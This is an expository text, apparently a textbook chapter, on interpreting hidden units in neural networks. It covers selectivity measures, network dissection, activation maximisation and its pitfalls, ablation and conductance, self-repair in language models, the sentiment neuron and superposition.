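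Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
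| Precision: monarchs among the 60 most active images | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Informedness: hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Monarchs that are among the 60 most active images | 59 of 1,241, or 5% |
| Monarchs with an activation of exactly zero | 72 of 1,241, or 6% |

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the best informedness were not monarchs. (Their other figures for the unit imply slightly less than 99%.) A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but misses nearly all the monarchs. No unit was more active for every image in a class than for any image outside it. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, and that precision and the selectivity index are misleading.

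The first of these conclusions depends a lot on what "detector" means, as they partly concede. Only about one image in 580 shows a monarch, so if a unit fired on every monarch and on 2% of other images, 92% of the images it fired on would not show monarchs. The low hit rate among the 60 most active images is better evidence against the label, because it doesn't depend on how rare monarchs are. It shows that a list of top examples can come almost entirely from one class and still represent a small and unusual part of that class.

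### Matching units to labelled concepts

Class labels can reveal only units that respond to whole classes, but a unit might respond to wheels, stripes or the colour red. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, using a labelled dataset they had assembled. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset shows where a lamp is in an image as well as whether there is one.

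This suits convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers at the time. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and has a separate activation for each, which together form a coarse map. Network dissection labels such a unit in four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, over all images and positions.
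3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), added up over the images:

IoU = pixels that are marked and show the concept / pixels that are marked or show the concept

For example, if a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 and the two overlap in 500, the IoU is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

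That threshold looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for not justifying it. If the marked regions and the concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means that 92% of the marked area lies outside the concept. Part of the explanation is that the method limits how high a score can be. A unit's marked regions cover 0.5% of the dataset, so if a concept covers 5%, even a unit active only inside the concept can score no more than about 0.1. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. The counts are therefore useful for comparisons, such as between single units and mixtures of units, but a figure such as "93 concepts" means little without the threshold.

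In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. They compared the top 1% of each unit's activations with pixel labels produced by a second network, and found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the scene network's training labels covered only places, such as runways and hangars.

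They also tested whether this unit's activation could separate airplanes from other objects in a new set of photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else, was 85.6%. On the same scale, the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues rejected would score 91%. The two research groups mostly disagree about the standard a unit should meet, not about how the units behave. If the airplane unit is equally accurate on airplanes and other objects, and two images in 1,000 show airplanes, only about 1% of the images it picks out will show airplanes.

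People mostly accepted network dissection's labels for units in the higher layers. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) showed raters the top image patches for AlexNet units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters approved 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Since the raters saw only top patches, they could not judge whether the labels fit the units' responses to other images. Gale and colleagues examined three units with the best dissection scores for "bus", in three different networks, and none reached the 75% precision required in the 2014 work.

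The method can also find only what is on its list. A unit that responds to something not on the list will look uninterpretable or get the closest label. In AlexNet, human raters described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as responding to windows, which the method labelled "chequered".

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how far the labels depend on the dataset. They dissected one scene classifier twice, using two of the image collections that Bau and colleagues had combined. About half of the 123 units they labelled got very different names:

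| Unit | Label from the first collection (IoU) | Label from the second collection (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 185 | chair (0.08) | horse (0.15) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |

When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored units for the label from the other collection, the result was usually below 0.04, which makes it less likely that unit 239 is polysemantic and responds to both pool tables and horses. The collections differ in content, with dogs in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other, and a pool table may just be the closest match in the first collection to some unlisted pattern. As with BERT, each dataset gave a clear result on its own, and the problem became visible only when the results were compared.

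### Constructing an input from scratch

Activation maximisation needs no collection of inputs. It treats the search for a preferred input as a problem for the gradient. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Start with random noise, compute the derivative of the unit's activation a with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel a little way uphill:

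new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x

Repeating this many times produces an image that activates the unit strongly.

The toy network illustrates the procedure and two ways it can fail. Its hidden unit h2 is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At the input (0.6, 0.6), h2 is 0.2 and both derivatives are 1, so a step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.7), where h2 is 0.4. If neither input may exceed 1, the search ends at (1, 1). But from (0.2, 0.3) the search never moves, because the ReLU is off and both derivatives are 0. The other unit, h1, has the same preferred input, (1, 1), even though it computes a different function and responds whenever either input is on.

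For an image classifier, the plain procedure usually produces something that looks like noise. An image has many thousands of pixels, and a great many patterns that no photograph contains can raise an activation. Researchers therefore add a penalty, or regulariser, and maximise

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, described in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Other methods blur or shift the image slightly between steps. Some search only among images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce.

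The penalty makes the image readable, but part of what people see then comes from the researcher. *I know it when I see it* (2017) calls regularisation a kind of interpretation in advance, because it expresses the unit's behaviour in terms of natural images. The result also depends on the starting image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) showed that one unit can have several kinds of preferred image, and a single search finds only one of them. In a well-known example, different starting images and objectives for one unit gave cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

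People can get some information from these pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw constructed images for a group of hidden units and then judged which of two photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when they saw strongly activating photographs instead. Gale and colleagues set a harder task, asking volunteers whether a unit's constructed images had an object, animal or place in common. Under 5% of the units in two hidden layers got a yes from at least 80% of the volunteers. The two results are compatible, since a texture can help someone choose between photographs without being an object that anyone can name.

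### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the constructed image can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They built a network with this defect on purpose. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to donuts. A third unit, E, is a small classifier that they trained to return 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that appear during activation maximisation. In simplified form, the added circuit is

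B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, the feather unit. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The constructed image for A therefore shows a donut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

They did this for every unit in the last layer of the network Inception-V1, and could make the constructed images show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no classifier. Constructed images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so Geirhos and colleagues added units with biases so negative that only constructed images could activate them. All 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 then had almost the same constructed image, and accuracy didn't change.

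Nobody has reason to think that ordinary training produces such circuits, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. A good constructed image for the class "cat" should activate roughly the same hidden units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

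People who have seen constructed images can predict responses to photographs much better than chance, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far in concluding that the images do not explain how networks process natural ones. But the test does undermine the common practice of using the images to infer the intermediate steps by which a network recognises a real object. Their more moderate practical advice is to use the images to get ideas about a unit and test those ideas by other means.

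They also proved that no better regulariser can guarantee a reliable result. Suppose a user knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations, and wants to predict the activation on some other input. Two plain weighted sums show the problem:

f(x1, x2) = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2

g(x1, x2) = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, both functions have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so a user can't tell from these extremes alone whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum. For neural networks in general, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of using the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. Such a guarantee is possible only under strong assumptions, for example that the function is a straight line in a single input.

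Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this result describes the worst case, and many real units may not have this problem. The result also applies to a perfect search of a dataset if the researcher keeps only the examples with the highest and lowest activations. Recording the activations in between removes the problem for the inputs tested.

### What recording leaves open

On the four possible inputs of the XOR network, h2 is selective by every test. It is active only on (1, 1), so its top example is typical of everything that activates it. For "both inputs are on", it has a selectivity index of 1, with no misses and no false alarms. Activation maximisation, from a suitable starting point, leads to the same input. From this evidence, a researcher might reasonably suppose that h2 helps to raise the output when both inputs are on.

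Unit h2 lowers the output because its outgoing weight is −2. Every recording of h2 would be the same if that weight were +2, so recordings alone don't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. A unit's selectivity doesn't indicate its importance either. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes ablation studies in which highly selective units mattered no more than others.

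## What does a hidden unit do to the output?

In the XOR network, h2 connects to the output through a single weight, so the unit's contribution of −2 at (1, 1) is its whole effect on the output.

In a deeper network, a hidden unit affects the output through more layers, and a large outgoing weight doesn't prove that the unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons for this in *Skeletonization* (1988). The effects of several large weights may cancel. The units in the next layer may be saturated, so that even a large input hardly changes their activation, or their own outgoing weights may be small. Or the hidden unit may have almost the same activation for every input, in which case a bias could replace it.

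They measured what they called a unit's relevance by comparing the network's error E on the training set with and without the unit:

relevance = E(without the unit) − E(with the unit)

With n units and p training examples, this takes about n × p runs. To save time, they imagined a dial α on each unit that multiplies its activation before the next layer receives it. The unit works normally at α = 1 and has no effect at α = 0. If the error changed at a constant rate as the dial turned, then

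relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1

and backpropagation gives this for every unit at once. Because α multiplies the activation a, the chain rule makes ∂E/∂α equal to a · ∂E/∂a. The 1988 estimate is therefore gradient times activation, applied to the error instead of the output.

Mozer and Smolensky tested the relevance estimate on a network with four on/off inputs. The network had to answer "yes" if inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). Training produced one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception, which covers only one of the 16 possible input patterns. Over 100 trained networks, the estimate based on absolute error averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. This happened because the slope of the squared error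 shrinks towards zero as an answer approaches its target, and the networks had learned the exception last and least exactly. Mozer and Smolensky therefore used the absolute error to measure relevance.

### Conductance

For an output y and a hidden unit with activation a, gradient times activation is a · ∂y/∂a. It estimates how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero. Like gradient times input, it is zero wherever the output is locally flat, even if the unit has a large total effect. It can also overestimate the effect. If the output is ReLU(a − 1) and a is 1.1, setting a to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, but the score is 1.1 because the slope is 1.

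This is a corrected version of an example from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?* Their alternative, conductance, extends integrated gradients to hidden units. For a hidden unit h, a baseline x′ and an input x,

Cond(h) = Σi (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xi) dt

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). One derivative describes how an input changes the unit, and the other describes how the unit changes the output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that there is a cheaper way to get the same total. Follow the unit's activation along the line from baseline to input, multiply each small change in it by the output's slope with respect to the unit, and add up the products. In the example, the slope is 0 until the activation reaches 1, and 1 for the last 0.1, so the conductance is 0.1, which is the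 whole output.

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the XOR network, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives h1 a conductance of 2 and h2 a conductance of −2. Integrated gradients assigned 0 to both inputs in this case, but conductance shows that two strong effects inside the network cancel.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores for ranking units in an image classifier with 5,484 convolutional units. For 100 photographs, they removed each score's ten top-ranked units one at a time and correlated the scores with the resulting drop in the class score. They also trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of image apart using only each score's five top-ranked units.

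| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal | Accuracy with five chosen units |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 47% |
| Internal influence (average slope along the line) | 0.49 | 49% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 57% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 69% |

A unit's activation is almost no help in predicting its effect on the output. Gradient times activation correlates best with the effect of removing a unit, partly because removing one unit at a time is close to measuring a slope, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. Each score was also tested on its own top ten units, so the correlations come from different sets of units. The classifiers are a fairer comparison, and conductance did best there. In a further test, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance units was enough to change the network's answer.

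### What to put in place of the activation

Removing a unit sounds like a single operation, but the next layer still needs a number from it. Researchers usually use zero, the unit's mean activation, or its activation on another input, which is known as resample ablation when the other input is random. For h2, whose mean over the four inputs is 0.25, the choice gives very different results:

| Input | Intact output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 0.25 | h2 borrowed from a random input |
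|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 or 0 |

Setting h2 to zero changes only the answer for (1, 1), from 0 to 2, which correctly suggests that h2 lowers the output there. On the other three inputs h2 was already off, so setting it to its mean turns it on slightly. This changes all four answers and makes h2 seem to matter for every input. The mean squared error is nevertheless lower with the mean (0.75) than with zero (1).

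Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is sometimes better than replacing it with zero. If a unit has an activation of 5 on every input, it carries no information, but setting it to zero could badly disrupt the network by shifting every sum in the next layer, while setting it to its mean would change nothing. Zero makes most sense for a ReLU unit that usually outputs zero. That may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that, in convolutional networks trained on small photographs, replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with the mean.

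A borrowed value is at least one that the unit really produces, and with a carefully chosen second input the researcher knows what the comparison is about. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use pairs of statements that differ only in the detail that makes one true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on the other, they describe any replacement value by its dose λ:

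a(λ) = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 + λ · [a(x) − a(x′)]/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 swaps in its value from the other statement. If the neuron's activation is 4 on the current statement and −2 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −1/3, which is past neutral towards the opposite answer. If the activations are 5 and 1, zero is a dose of −1.5, which is beyond the opposite answer. A researcher who sets the neuron to zero on every prompt and averages the results is therefore mixing interventions of different strengths, so even this simple procedure requires checking what values the neuron normally takes.

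### Do selective units matter more?

Researchers could use ablation to test whether the units that are easiest to describe also affect the output most. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Ari Morcos and colleagues, studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero in turn and compared the resulting increase in loss with the unit's class selectivity index.

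Selectivity and damage were almost uncorrelated in the digit network, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. Selective units in the ImageNet network were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

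Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They worked mainly with AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

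Both results can be true because a large drop in one class barely changes overall accuracy. If accuracy falls by 23 points in one class out of 365, overall accuracy falls by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but it was a much better guide to the largest drop in any one class.

The largest of 365 drops tends to exaggerate a unit's effect, since some class will do badly by chance whatever one removes. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations into random mixtures of units, removed one mixture at a time and rotated the rest back. The largest drop was smaller than when they removed a real unit, so the concentrated damage is specific to the units. They could also predict from a unit's selectivity which class its removal would harm most. In networks they had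 not used to fit the predictor, they were right 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

Other studies show the same split. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a unit in a digit classifier that affected almost only the digit 1 but was no more important overall than other units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off class-specific units in an audio model lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech, while switching off the same number of random units had smaller, scattered effects.

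Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units to begin with. They instead added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss − α · (mean selectivity index)

The extra term penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy at 0.12 was about the same as without the extra term, and it fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below roughly 0.10. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at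 every strength tested.

The penalty might have shifted class selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of activations with the highest class selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers can do without much class selectivity, but it doesn't establish what selective units do in a network that has them. One network may still depend on those units even if another can be trained to work without them. Leavitt and Morcos's result is therefore compatible with the damage to bedrooms and waterfalls, though it does count against the idea that a network needs to be built from class detectors to work well.

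A unit's effect on the output also depends on the stage of training and the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through training on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity in those layers permanently harmed the network if the penalty was applied from the start and kept on, but made little difference if it began one pass later. In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers.

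These scores all measure selectivity for whole classes, so a unit that responds to wheels gets a low score even if it matters for recognizing cars, buses and bicycles. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features like wheels.

### Why a unit can matter even if removing it has no effect

Suppose two units both have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum capped at 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating one unit at a time therefore gives both units a score of 0. Gradient times activation also gives both 0, because the output is flat at these activations. Conductance gives each unit 0.5 if both activations rise together from a baseline of 0.

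Trained networks often have such spare capacity. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that they could often delete a hidden unit without retraining and still meet their accuracy target. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, can encourage spare capacity, because a network loses less information when other units hold copies of it. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The networks' training accuracy held until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate, then soon dropped sharply.

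One remedy is to remove units in groups. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes a chosen set of components, then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging as a result.

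Removal is also harder to interpret in language models, because later layers can partly compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this compensation in another layer's output when they ablated one attention layer. It happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later layers do with it. Then

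self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Over a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

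Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so everything that remains gets scaled up. If S′ is the new divisor,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (old score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scaling offsets more than half of the drop in the head's direct effect, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, setting the output to zero produced this effect more reliably than substituting an output from other text, so the choice of replacement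 matters here too.

Another part comes from neurons that normally subtract some of what an earlier component adds. When that component goes, they subtract less, which looks like help. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains compensation in general: the opposing neurons are active all along, and no backup switches on. They tested the idea on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they altered one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, and measured how the effect E of a later component depended on the dose:

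E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the dose. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, while a standing opposition should give a straight line with a negative slope γ. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of 81 later components, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the effects at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

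This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task, but weaker evidence that it alone explains self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity and tested them on one narrow kind of question. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so the mix of causes probably varies.

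### The sentiment neuron

These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, as the best-known single unit in a language model shows. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which updates its hidden units as it reads text in order, on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of the network's 4,096 hidden units to separate positive from negative film reviews.

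"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" reports that a single threshold on one hidden unit's activation classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The paper concludes that this activation held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The unit became known as the sentiment neuron, although it isn't a neuron in the transformer sense used here.

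In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and trained the classifier again:

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

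Deleting the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the short reviews, classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the one that used the sentiment unit alone. The first conclusion was wrong. The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient for classification, but it isn't necessary because the other units also contain plenty of information about sentiment.

Neither test shows whether the language model itself uses the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the data given to a separate classifier, which could learn to use other units instead. Radford and colleagues also found evidence that the unit can affect what the language model writes. When they held the unit at 1 while the model wrote reviews, the reviews were positive. When they held it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative, with some cheerful sentences mixed in. To find out how much the model normally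 depends on the unit, a researcher would have to ablate it while the model predicts real reviews and check whether words of praise and complaint become harder to predict.

Later work has moved away from looking for one special unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a range of language models represent sentiment mostly along one direction in activation space, which can involve many units. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour.

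### Turning a unit up

Raising an activation, instead of removing it, can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the XOR network, an activation of 1 is normal for h2. At (0, 0), however, h1 is 0, and setting h2 to 1 produces a combination that can't otherwise occur, because h1 is always exactly 1 higher than h2 when h2 is on. The output becomes −2, although the intact network returns only 0 or 1 for the four inputs. A researcher might conclude that h2 pushes the output below zero, when it actually cancels the 2 that comes from h1.

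The same caution applies to the sentiment unit. Its activation normally rises and falls as the model reads, so holding it at an extreme for a whole review shows what effect the unit can have, which may be larger than its usual effect. Smaller changes and values taken from real text give better evidence of the usual effect. Testing several sizes of change shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at the extreme.

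Ahmad and colleagues deliberately used doses far beyond the normal range, down to −7, which is four times the change needed to swap the two statements. At those doses the responses levelled off and no longer followed straight lines. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reversed its effect over the full range of doses. In the unaltered model it lowered the score of the correct verdict relative to the wrong one by 2.1, but it raised that relative score by 3.9 when the earlier neurons were pushed far enough. Someone who tested it only at the strongest doses would conclude that it supports the correct answer.

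## Does one unit stand for one thing?

Labels such as "waterfall unit" and "sentiment neuron" assume that a single unit is the right thing to label. A researcher could also label any weighted sum of a layer's activations. Like a single unit, the sum 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2 has one value for each input, its own top examples and its own effect on the output. Each such sum measures the activations along one direction in the layer's activation space. A single unit is the special case in which one activation gets all the weight.

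### Units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that scored highest on single units of an image classifier and those that scored highest on random directions in the same layer. The two kinds of image set looked equally coherent. The researchers concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than individual units, contains the meaning in the upper layers.

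Bau, Zhou and colleagues reached a different answer in 2017 with network dissection, which compares units' activations with labelled pixels. They rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, replacing each unit with a random mixture of units. The rotation can be reversed exactly, so it loses no information, but most of the concept detectors disappeared. If units were no more likely than random directions to match a concept, the number of detectors should have stayed about the same.

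The two results are compatible, because Szegedy's test is much easier to pass than matching a concept's pixels over a whole dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that random directions in BERT also passed a test like Szegedy's. The ablations by Zhou, Sun and colleagues also favour units, since removing a real unit did more concentrated damage than removing a random mixture. But the pixel-matching and ablation experiments compare units only with random mixtures. A unit that responds to both cats and cars would probably still beat a random mixture of hundreds of units, and a carefully chosen direction might beat them both.

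Like a transformer's neurons, these units are also special because the activation function acts on each one separately. Suppose two ReLU units have weighted sums of 1 and −1. Their activations are 1 and 0. Now rotate the sums by 45 degrees before applying the ReLUs:

(1 + (−1))/√2 = 0 and (1 − (−1))/√2 = 1.41

Neither number is negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Applying the same ReLUs along different directions therefore produces a different network.

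Unrelated things can cancel out when they share a unit, which favors separate units during training. For example, if a wheel raises a ReLU unit's sum by 1 and a leaf lowers it by 1, the unit outputs 0 for a picture with both, and later layers get no information about the wheel from that unit. Training may still produce shared units if such cancellations are rare enough.

### Cat faces and car fronts

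The most famous case of apparent mixing is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The unit responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes this unit and also a circuit (a group of units and the weights between them) in which a car detector seemed to feed into a set of units that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units, from which later layers could recover it.

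The explanation they proposed was superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions, and warns against confusing it with polysemantic units. A small example shows the difference. Let two units store two features as

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

Suppose two hidden units compute h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. Both units are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But there are only two features, and a later layer can recover each one exactly, for example x1 = (h1 + h2)/2. A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove superposition. Superposition does imply polysemantic units if every feature affects at least one unit, because when there are more features than units, some unit must respond to at least two.

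### Two features in one unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when it pays to share units, using networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of features, most of them 0 at any one time. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

rebuilt x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the space of hidden units. Each off-diagonal entry of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how much two of these directions overlap. Any overlap lets one feature interfere with another, but there can't be more non-overlapping directions than hidden units.

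The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0:

h = x1 − x2

rebuilt x1 = ReLU(h)

rebuilt x2 = ReLU(−h)

Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other:

| x1 | x2 | Share of inputs | h | Rebuilt x1 | Rebuilt x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
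| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, because they then cancel each other out. That happens on 0.25% of inputs. If the unit stored x1 alone, the network would miss x2 on 5% of inputs, 20 times as often.

Sharing a unit stops helping when the features are common. If each of two features is on independently with probability p, the mean squared error from sharing, added over both features, is 2p². A network that stores x1 perfectly and always outputs the average for x2 has an error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. The error also depends on how often the features occur together. Two that never do can share a unit without error, while two that always do would cancel every time. Superposition therefore predicts odd pairs such as cats and cars, which rarely appear in the same place in a photograph.

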